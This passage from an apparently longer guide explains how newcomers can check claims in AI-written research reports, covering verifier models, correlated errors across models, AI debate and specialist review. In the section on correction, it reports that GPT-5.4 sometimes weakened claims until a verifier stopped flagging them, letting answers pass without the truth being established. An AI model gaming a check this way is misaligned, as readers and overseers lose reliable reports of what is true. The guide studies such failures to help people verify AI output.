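Old errors can also survive when readers don't check background claims. Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs. Authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. By 2017, fewer than a fifth of the citations had mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. A newcomer with no medical training could have seen this restriction by opening the letter.

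Some interviewees thought checking the literature was mainly the author's job. Yet in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI, 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

In the survey by Fang and colleagues, the most common obstacle was lack of time (88 percent), followed by difficulty finding the exact statement in the source (63 percent). Unfamiliarity with the field was less common (43 percent). Much of the work is therefore searching, which a newcomer can do as well as a specialist.

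### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a wrong AI answer and under-reliance when they reject a right one. When a reader checks claims for errors, over-reliance is a miss and under-reliance is a false alarm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the goal, "appropriate reliance", as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

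General warnings do little to help readers catch AI errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to AI errors and finds that such warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one trial, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false statements.

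More specific help seems to work better, although there is less evidence for it. People found more errors when they were told where a particular system tended to fail. They accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw sources or contradictions, but explanations alone made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues that found a benefit from sources, the researchers had chosen accurate, high-quality ones, so a reader who opened one could discover that the answer was wrong. This need not conflict with Li and Aral's finding that even fake references raise trust, because a fake reference gives the reader no way to find the error.

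Some interventions reduce misses only by making people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people used AI advice to answer logic questions and make numerical estimates. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, they grew more confident after poor decisions.

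A made-up example shows how a warning can lead a reader to make more mistakes. Suppose a reader checks 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and accepts 80 percent of the sound claims and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The reader accepts 8 wrong claims and rejects 16 sound ones, which makes 24 mistakes. If a stern warning then lowers both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points, the reader accepts only 4 wrong claims but rejects 32 sound ones, which makes 36 mistakes. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong claim does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

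People sometimes trust AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI models. They failed to follow correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped, and abandoned their own correct answers for wrong advice in only 1.7 percent. The second figure rose above 10 percent when two models gave the same wrong answer. The teams could compare the advice with their own answers, but a newcomer reading a research report often doesn't have an answer to compare.

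### Working habits for a newcomer

These experiments support some checking habits, but they used short answers, so applying their results to long reports is an inference. None of the experiments tested a complete routine for checking a long report.

- **Choose the claims in advance.** A reader who waits until something seems wrong will miss references that look plausible.

- **Check one source at a time.** Open it beside the report and check all the selected claims that cite it. In the CSIRO experiment, five answers shared each article, which probably helped people with the full article to average 46 seconds per answer.

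- **Read the passage before any explanation of it.** Write down in a few words what the passage states, then compare that with the claim. An AI explanation can be useful afterwards, because a mismatch between the explanation and the passage may reveal an error. No experiment here compared the two orders directly, but people who saw only passages caught about twice as many errors as people who saw only an explanation.

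- **Match the amount of reading to the claim.** A few paragraphs may be enough for a place, a date or a single figure. For a summary or a list, look through the whole article, including its limitations.

- **Allow a third verdict.** Participants in the CSIRO experiment had to mark each answer right or wrong. Those with passages rejected about 11 of every 70 sound answers, perhaps because the paragraphs left out something they needed. "Not verified" would have been a better verdict.

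- **Copy the words that settle the verdict.** If no words in the source settle it, the claim is still unchecked, however confident the reader feels. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and others in which 77 people worked with an AI model that gave some false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, skipped the initial reading of the task and accepted false statements despite hesitating over them.

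## A second AI model as the checker

Participants in the CSIRO experiment missed about a quarter of the wrong answers even with the full article open. A second AI model, called a verifier here, can check far more claims than a person in the same time. But it also misses errors and flags correct claims as wrong, and most published evaluations assume that its verdicts are right.

### A verifier tested on heart guidelines

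In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested that assumption with 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, split the answer into single claims, compared each general claim with five passages from the guidelines, and labeled it "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable". GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the new answer, for up to three rounds.

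The researchers tried four ways of finding passages and ran each three times, for a total of 1,920 runs. In the first round of checking, the verifier flagged claims as refuted 606 times. The researchers audited every flag by hand, and a practicing internist confirmed the real errors.

| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline (a real error) | 284 | 47% |
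| The claim agrees with the guideline (the verifier's mistake) | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Many of these flags concern the same claims. The verifier flagged 160 different claims, and 59 of them (37 percent) were real errors. Whether we count every flag or count each claim once, a flag was more likely to be mistaken than right.

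Two-thirds of the real errors were near misses, such as a slightly wrong threshold or "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". In only 10 percent, the cited part of the guideline didn't contain what the report attributed to it. A newcomer who opens the right page can usually see a wrong number or a changed verb, so many of these flags would be easy to resolve.

A stronger verifier may do better, but it can repeat the weaker one's mistakes. When GPT-5.4 checked the same claims and passages, it confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors but also 113 of the 235 mistaken flags. When both models refuted a claim, the flag was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when GPT-5.4 did not confirm it.

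### Why disagreement is useful

The audit of flags can't show how many errors the verifier accepted. To estimate that, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 300 accepted claims again. It disputed 11. The internist then reviewed all 11, along with 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's decisions.

| Accepted claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
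|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by GPT-5.4 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% | 9.7–56.6% |
| Not disputed (random sample) | 89 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.6–7.8% |

A disputed claim was about twelve times as likely to be wrong as an undisputed one, although this estimate is based on five errors in total. Checking the sources for 11 disputed claims would turn up three errors, while checking them for 11 undisputed claims would usually turn up none.

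However, a reader who checked only the disputed claims would miss roughly two-thirds of the errors that the verifier missed. At an error rate of 2.2 percent, the 289 undisputed claims would contain six or seven errors, about twice as many as the disputed claims.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7 percent of final answers still contained a real error, but that figure covers only claims the verifier was still flagging at the end. They also estimate that 3.2 percent of accepted claims, or about 452 of 14,274, were wrong. That is roughly one undetected error for every four of the 1,920 answers, though the confidence interval runs from one error per 20 answers to one per two.

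At these rates, the verifier would flag about four claims in a report with 100 checkable claims, two of them correctly, and would miss about three errors. It may do worse on a long report covering several subjects, because the answers in this study were short, the guidelines were well organized, and the researchers had checked the text of every table and figure against the original. One internist made all the expert judgments. GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers it judged, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

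### When the correction adds an error

The verifier was still flagging 49 real errors in the final answers, and the correction step had introduced 17 of them (35 percent). Most of the harm from correction came after false alarms, when the verifier rejected a correct claim and GPT-5.4 changed it. Of the 19 different claims that correction made worse, 15 had originally been correct.

Rewriting can also hide a problem. GPT-5.4 sometimes weakened a claim until the verifier stopped flagging it, so an answer could pass without anyone establishing what was true. A reader should therefore ask the verifier only for verdicts, and change a claim only after reading the source.

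### What repeated runs add

A single run caught 36 to 41 percent of the 59 known errors, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. Three runs together caught 71 to 80 percent. Of the errors caught, only about 12 percent turned up in all three runs, and more than half in just one.

The improvement is close to what chance would produce. If each run independently catches 38 percent of the errors, three runs catch

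1 − (1 − 0.38)³ = 76 percent.

Both rates are too high as estimates for all errors, because the 59 known errors are those that at least one run flagged. Each run also seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some errors may not have been present in every run. Running a verifier three times on a fixed report may therefore add less.

Repeating the check also adds false alarms. If each run independently flags 10 percent of sound claims, three runs will flag 27 percent of them at least once. The number of flags on a claim can help the reader decide what to check first. In the cardiology study, 56 percent of the claims flagged under all four search methods were real errors, compared with 26 percent of those flagged under only one.

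Repeating a question can't remove an error that a model makes every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model answer medical exam questions eight times each. In the first round, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4 percent).

### Why two models make the same mistake

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if they made their mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

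Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times its usual error rate.

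The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases. The numbers in parentheses show what would happen if the two models made errors independently.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 887 (841) | 30 (76) |
| **Model A wrong** | 30 (76) | 53 (7) |

A reader who relied on one model would be wrong 8.3 percent of the time. If two models made independent errors, they would agree in 848 cases and be wrong in 7 of them, or 0.8 percent. With shared errors, they agree in 940 cases and are wrong in 53 of them, or 5.6 percent. Agreement from a second model therefore lowers the risk of error by about a third, compared with about nine-tenths if the errors were independent.

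The 60 disagreements are far more informative. One of the two models must be wrong in each, so model A is wrong half the time. The cardiology study shows a similar contrast between disputed and undisputed claims.

More models add less than their number suggests. A common formula converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). This makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent of the total. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item.

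A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best of them alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Some panels of models are much more reliable. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 math problems. Two of those six answers were actually correct but in an unexpected format. On the other four questions, the models all relied on the same mistaken assumption or rule of thumb.

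Models may share fewer errors when they check a claim against a text than when they answer from memory, but none of these studies compared the two directly. The text can also mislead both models. In the cardiology study, both verifiers saw the same five short passages, which may explain why GPT-5.4 repeated so many of the mistaken flags. A verifier should see enough of the source to find the conditions and exceptions that apply to a claim.

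### Another developer's model and a new session

A model is bad at catching its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, every verifier accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers from models in their own family. The more a verifier resembled the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

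Choosing a checker from another developer reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as closely correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a small open one gave a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many errors a second reviewer finds. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the same model in a new session found 56 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews caught only 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 57 percent. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, together found 64, or 43 percent.

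Mixed pairs may have found more errors because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model from Claude. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 planted errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Results varied between runs, with mixed pairs finding 45 to 57 percent of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews finding 30 to 43 percent. A program decided which findings matched the planted errors, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

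The evidence for using a new session is weaker. A single review in the session that produced the text did about as well as one in a new session. A second review in the original session found 23 percent of the errors, compared with 27 percent for a single review in a new session, and a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error. Opening a new session takes little effort and prevents the checker from seeing the earlier conversation.

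### Two models arguing before a reader

A newcomer can also have a second model argue against the first. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge who knows less picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A newcomer reading a specialized report is in a similar position.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could read the story argued for opposing answers over three rounds, before judges who could not read it. A program marked every quote that matched the story word for word, and the judges knew to trust only those quotes. For comparison, other judges questioned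 a single model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

Two later experiments used claims about the real world, on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19. Before and after an exchange with GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite, the participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of at most 100 words.

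The table shows how often human judges were right, first without help and then after hearing the arguments.

| Experiment | One model arguing | Two models arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate helped in all three experiments, while a single advocate helped only in the first, where the judges had no other access to the story. In the COVID-19 experiment, when a single advocate argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49 percent of them kept their answer. Judges changed 12 to 20 percent of their correct answers to wrong ones after a debate, depending on their initial confidence, compared with 27 to 41 percent after hearing a single advocate.

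The gains after debate don't make the judges reliable. In the newest experiment, the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, a final score of 58 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing between two options. The starting score was low partly because the researchers had selected about half of the judges for their mistaken beliefs about the subject. No outside specialist had verified the statements the researchers treated as true.

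How well debate works also depends on the debaters' skill. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reached the right answer 84 percent of the time with human debaters, compared with 74 percent with a single human adviser. With the AI models of the time, debate had no advantage (78 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single AI adviser), partly because those models argued poorly for wrong answers.

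Replacing the human judge with a model gives mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 percent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at recognizing right answers.

When a claim's source is openly available, a newcomer can read it, which none of these judges could do. People who could read the whole story answered at least 89 percent of such questions correctly, so debate did about as well as reading the text, but no better. Debate is more useful for questions the source can't settle, such as whether the source itself is mistaken or whether contrary evidence exists.

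Asking the second model for the strongest objection is useful for the same reason, but it makes the model argue only one side. The reader should therefore also ask for the best support, and require a passage for each, because evidence matters more than argument here. In *Unanimously Wrong*, researchers gave a model documents that might contradict its unanimous answers. It abandoned 14 to 27 percent of its wrong answers and only 3 to 6 percent of its right ones. Right answers were much more common, though, so a changed answer did not prove that the original was wrong.

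### Instructing a verifier

None of these studies tested the following steps as a complete routine, but each step addresses a weakness that they found.

1. **Choose a strong model from another developer.** If Google's agent wrote the report, use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, for example. A small, cheap model may add little except false alarms.

2. **Open a new session.** Leave out who wrote the report, what other models decided and which verdict you expect.

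3. **Give it one claim and the source text.** Copy the sentence exactly, along with any earlier sentence it depends on. Paste the text of the source instead of a link, because a model that can't open the link may answer from memory. If the source is too long, include the relevant results, the tables, the methods and the limitations.

4. **Ask for support and for the strongest objection.** Require an exact passage for each.

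5. **Run the same request three times, each in a new session.** Keep a flag even if only one run raises it. For a decisive claim, use a second developer's model for one of the runs.

6. **Open the source for every flag and every disagreement.** Don't settle them by majority vote or ask the model to rewrite the claim.

An instruction could read:

> Below are one claim from a report and the text of the source it cites. The claim may be right or wrong. Use only the source text, not your own knowledge. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately. For each part, copy the exact passage that best supports it, with its page or section. If there is none, write "no passage found". Then give the strongest objection that the source text justifies against the claim, and copy the exact passage behind it. Check the claim's number, group studied, date, comparison and strength of wording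 against the text. If the text gives no reason to object, say so. Finally, mark each part "supported", "partly supported", "contradicted" or "not found". Do not rewrite the claim.

The instruction to use only the text prevents a common kind of false alarm. Song attributed 187 false alarms to reviewers relying on their own training data. In most, the reviewer said that a feature or tool did not exist. The count is approximate because Song classified the false alarms by keyword.

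### Settling the flags

The reader should first search the source for each passage the checking model quoted. If a passage isn't there, the model's reply is worthless as evidence, whatever its verdict. If it is there, the reader should read the surrounding paragraph before the model's reasoning, as with any AI explanation.

For example, the verifier might raise two flags on the first section's claim about a 2021 roof paint trial in Seville. One is that the trial measured electricity use, not household bills. The verifier copies a sentence from the article's results, which the reader finds above the table containing the 23 percent figure. This flag is correct, so the reader can mark the part of the claim about household bills "not found".

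In its other flag, the verifier gives the trial's year as 2022, but that is the publication year, which it copied from the first page. The reader searches for "July" and finds in the methods section that the measurements were taken in 2021, so this flag is a false alarm. A model that corrected the report automatically would have fixed the first error but added a new one.

A verdict of "not found" also needs checking. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) found that the language model Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 289 of 858 scientific claims that were supported. The study also paired language models with a program built only to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. When the two agreed, they were right 78 to 91 percent of the time, more often than either was alone. Treating every disagreement as "Not Enough Evidence" made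 the results worse, so it is better to use disagreements to choose which sources to open.

If the source supports a decisive claim but the reader doubts the source, it may help to set up a debate between two new AI sessions with web search. The reader can ask one to argue that the claim is right and the other that it is wrong, both with links and exact quotes. The reader should then compare the sources rather than how persuasive the arguments are. If neither argument gives a passage that the reader can find, the claim is still unverified.

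Claims that pass every run also need some attention, because most of the remaining errors may be among them. At the 2.2 percent rate in the cardiology study, a reader would have to open the sources for about 45 such claims to find one error. A reader with an hour would do better to open the sources for the decisive claims first, regardless of the verifier's output, and then check the other claims it flagged.

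## Specialists checking reports in their own field

After opening the sources and settling the flags, a newcomer may still not know whether a study's methods were sound or whether other research contradicts it. A specialist is more likely to know, but specialists also miss errors in AI-written reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how well specialists check such reports unaided and whether evidence from an AI verifier helps them.

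### Specialists working alone

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published in their area as a first author and wrote six research questions about it. Three research agents answered the questions, one from OpenAI, one from Google and one open-source. Each specialist then chose one report from each agent to check. The study covered 15 such reports, which implies there were only five specialists.

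They judged 621 claims, about 40 per report. They had to compare each claim with published research in general, not just with the cited source, and a sentence failed if any part of it failed. Among the 621 were 143 known-answer claims. The researchers had made 120 of these by altering real sentences from the reports, for example:

- They swapped the authors of two findings about antibiotic resistance genes in soil.
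- They changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300.
- They turned one of several factors in language learners' listening scores into the primary factor.

The other 23 claims were sound, each with a narrow fact and a citation. The specialists knew that the set contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. When the researchers later revealed the answers, the specialists confirmed 99.3 percent of them.

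Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 87 of the 143 known-answer claims (60.8 percent), although they had reported high confidence. Because 84 percent of these claims were wrong by design, someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84 percent.

The 60.8 percent therefore mainly measures missed errors. The specialists made 56 mistakes. At most 23 of these were false alarms, because only 23 claims were sound, so the specialists missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors (28 percent). If they raised no false alarms, they missed 56 (47 percent). The paper doesn't report the exact number. With a 47 percent miss rate and no false alarms, the same specialists would score 91 percent on a report in which 20 of every 100 claims are wrong.

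The planted errors also didn't need much expert judgment to spot, and a newcomer with the right source open could find all three of the alterations above. The low score may have more to do with time and attention than with knowledge. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that people stayed focused for the first several claims and then got worse. The specialists had to find the evidence themselves, while the CSIRO participants had a short article in front of them.

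### A second look with an AI verifier's evidence

In each of the next three rounds, an AI verifier checked the same claims. If it disagreed with the current verdict, the specialist compared the verifier's evidence with the existing reasoning and decided which was better. The specialists didn't know how good the verifiers were, and the researchers had told them that both people and AI made mistakes. The verifiers got stronger from round to round, and the specialists' score rose to 80.4, then 85.3, then 90.9 percent.

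The table shows what happened to the known-answer claims in the first of these rounds. The counts follow from the paper's percentages.

| Specialist at first | AI verifier | Specialist afterwards | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (corrected) | 22.4% | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (resisted) | 13.3% | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
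| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (misled) | 2.8% | 4 |

The specialists' first verdicts differed from the AI verifier's on 63 claims, and their final verdicts were right on 51 of these. They would have been right on 40 if they had always accepted the verifier's verdict, and on 23 if they had never changed their minds. So they were weighing the evidence rather than just deferring to the AI.

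When the specialist and the verifier agreed, nobody checked the claim again, and 16 of the 80 shared verdicts were wrong. Errors of this kind made up more than half of those remaining after this round. Agreement between a specialist and an AI model is therefore useful evidence, but a decisive claim is still worth checking against its source.

Huang and colleagues describe no control group that took a second look without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from returning to a claim after a break, or from learning that somebody disputed it. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) found that people can improve without AI. In six workshops, 123 people working in the life sciences, from novices to senior experts, answered factual questions, saw one another's estimates, usually discussed them, and answered again. Average accuracy improved in every workshop.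 Those questions asked for quantities, so the size of the gain can't be compared with the 30-point rise in Huang's study, but a control group in that study would have shown how much of the rise came from the verifier.

A specialist with limited time doesn't have to settle every dispute. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the specialists had settled only a random half of the disputes in each round, and the final score was still 85.3 percent.

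### Why 27 percent is not the error rate of a report

After the last round, the specialists judged that 27 percent of the claims the researchers had left unaltered were unsupported. The researchers had chosen claims that mattered to a report's conclusion and, among those, favored ones that an AI verifier had already flagged, so the figure doesn't mean that 27 percent of an average report is wrong.

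Suppose, for example, that a report has 1,000 claims, 160 of them wrong, and a verifier flags 200 claims, including 100 of the wrong ones. If each flagged claim is three times as likely to enter the sample as an unflagged one, about 26 percent of the sample will be wrong, compared with 16 percent of the whole report. The paper doesn't give the weight it used, so nobody can calculate the true error rate from the sample's.

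The 27 percent also includes "inconclusive" claims, which may be true. For example, one report said the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty was reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. The specialist found recent reviews that praised it, but none that showed it was better than the alternatives.

### What the verifier and the specialists cost

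The study's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, writes several search queries and summarizes the documents it finds. It then searches each document for answers to detailed follow-up questions, because a summary may omit a condition that determines whether a claim is correct. If the evidence is still insufficient, it runs one more round of searching before giving a verdict with reasons.

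The table compares it with other verifiers on all 621 claims. The share of unsupported claims accepted is estimated from the paper's other accuracy figures.

| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Sound claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | about 20% | not given |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 12% | 20–25% | $1.16 |
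| The same, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | about 40% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 1% | about 75% | $0.18 |
| FIRE, an older fact-checker | 58.5% | 42% | about 40% | negligible |

GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim, often because it had found a page on the same topic. The low-cost version of DeepFact-Eval missed about twice as many errors as the full version, so the full version is worth the extra cost for decisive claims. These models are all from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

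The comparison favors DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had revised the answer key with its help. But it also did well on other test sets. In ExpertQA, a set of AI answers judged by experts, it disagreed with 90 of 200 expert verdicts. Other experts judged 30 of the disputed claims again without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. However, this second group could use AI tools, and nobody rechecked the claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the original experts agreed.

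A person can catch some of DeepFact-Eval's mistakes. In one case, it accepted a claim that researchers had trained a special model to grade long texts, because a later paper described their work that way. A human checker read the original work and found that the researchers had only used existing models as judges.

People took much longer than the verifier. The study took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. This includes 323 claims that the research team checked in computer science reports. First verdicts took roughly 17 minutes each, if the time was divided in the same way for all claims. Judging a dispute with the verifier's evidence took about 9 minutes in the next round and 5 in the last two, partly because the specialists already knew the reports. A specialist could therefore judge 3 or 4 claims from scratch in an hour, but perhaps 6 to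 12 disputes about familiar material.

### Credentials and track record

A newcomer also has to choose whom to ask. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) discusses five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. The same evidence can help a newcomer choose a specialist to check a report.

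Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to look up. A degree or a university post means that other experts have judged somebody competent. But this evidence can be out of date, as Grundmann points out in a survey also called *Experts*. The survey's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Credentials also help little in a public dispute, because there are usually well-qualified people on both sides.

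Among people who already work in a field, credentials are a poor guide to who will be most accurate. Participants in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues rated one another's expertise, mostly in line with experience. These ratings were only weakly correlated with accuracy on the test questions, and no correlation was statistically significant. The groups had at most 25 members, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, title, age and affiliation made no clear difference to the accuracy of 76 participants, though people with at least one publication judged their own uncertainty better.

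A newcomer can therefore use credentials to find people who work on the exact topic, without assuming that the most senior person is the best choice. A recent paper on the subject of the claim is a better sign that someone can check it than a prize for other work. In DeepFact's pilot, faculty members often noticed fewer fine details than PhD students, despite their broader knowledge. Specialists in training language models by trial and error were also slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on a nearby topic, language models that search for documents.

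Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anybody in the right place can see whether it happens. Someone who has made many correct predictions like this must know something the novice doesn't. Likewise, a car owner can see that a repair worked without understanding it.

Many fields lack such tests. Grundmann notes that history, mathematics and philosophy rarely make predictions that a layperson can check, and that scientists confirm many of their predictions only in laboratories. Levy (*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, 2024) adds that experts often disagree about what counts as success, as with the effects of COVID-19 lockdowns. If a track record were easy to interpret, people would usually have settled the dispute already.

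Even courts often lack evidence of an expert's tested ability. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined an Australian case with 11 experts and found information about the tested ability of only three. One of them, a bloodstain analyst, conceded under cross-examination that some earlier classifications in the case were wrong. A newcomer can rarely find a specialist's past results, but can create a very short track record by including questions about claims already known to be true or false.

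### Agreement, interests and arguments

If two experts agree, the second adds evidence only if they might have disagreed had the first been wrong. Goldman shows this with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance X accepts it if true / chance X accepts it if false) × (chance Y agrees with X if true / chance Y agrees with X if false)

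Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and expert X judges such claims correctly 80 percent of the time. If X accepts the claim, that multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes the probability 80 percent. If Y, an equally good expert, judges the claim independently and also accepts it, that multiplies the odds by 4 again and raises the probability to 94 percent. If Y only repeats what X believes, the probability stays at 80 percent. If Y agrees with X 90 percent of the time when X is right and 60 percent of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises the probability to 86 percent.

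Philosophers disagree about how far this applies. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, also holds that agreeing opinions count as only one if somebody could have predicted the agreement with certainty. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and gives a qualified defense of following the larger number of experts. Grundmann thinks scientists are usually independent enough for their consensus to be the best general guide. Levy replies that scientists necessarily rely on one another's work, and that only somebody who knows the field can tell when they rely on it too much.

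A newcomer who consults two specialists should choose people who are unlikely to share the same mistake. If the first is a co-author or former student of the person whose study the report cites, the second should come from another research group. A recent review article can also show whether a specialist's opinion is common in the field.

Interests are often easy to check, because many papers list their funding. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But a whole field can share an interest in making its results sound important, and comparing two of its members won't reveal that bias. Levy notes that each side in a dispute can accuse the other of bias, since scientists also compete for grants and prestige. A newcomer should ask whether the specialist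 has worked with, been paid by or competed with the people behind the cited research. Finding no such connection removes one reason for doubt, but doesn't show that the specialist is competent.

A newcomer can rarely judge a specialist's arguments directly. When two specialists disagree, Goldman suggests watching whether one answers every objection while the other cannot, but he warns that a skilled debater can look better informed than a real authority. Grundmann gives this test little weight, and Levy expects well-prepared debaters to beat real specialists who are less skilled at debate. Asking for the passage or study behind an argument is more useful, because the newcomer can at least check that it exists and matches what the specialist said.

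Levy objects more broadly that all five tests depend on whom the newcomer already trusts. People on opposite sides of a dispute can all look for credentials, agreement and honest motives, and each will find them among the sources they already believe. The tests work better for finding a competent person to consult than for settling a dispute that divides a field. If competent specialists disagree after seeing the same evidence, the newcomer should record the claim as disputed instead of choosing a side.

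### Using one hour of a specialist's time

A specialist who was sent the whole report would spend the hour reading it, and the newcomer can do much of the checking. One report in DeepFact claimed that the PILLAR trial of an injectable HIV prevention drug had found in 2024 that 75 percent of US participants preferred the drug to daily pills. The cited press release didn't mention the trial, which a newcomer could discover without help from a public health specialist.

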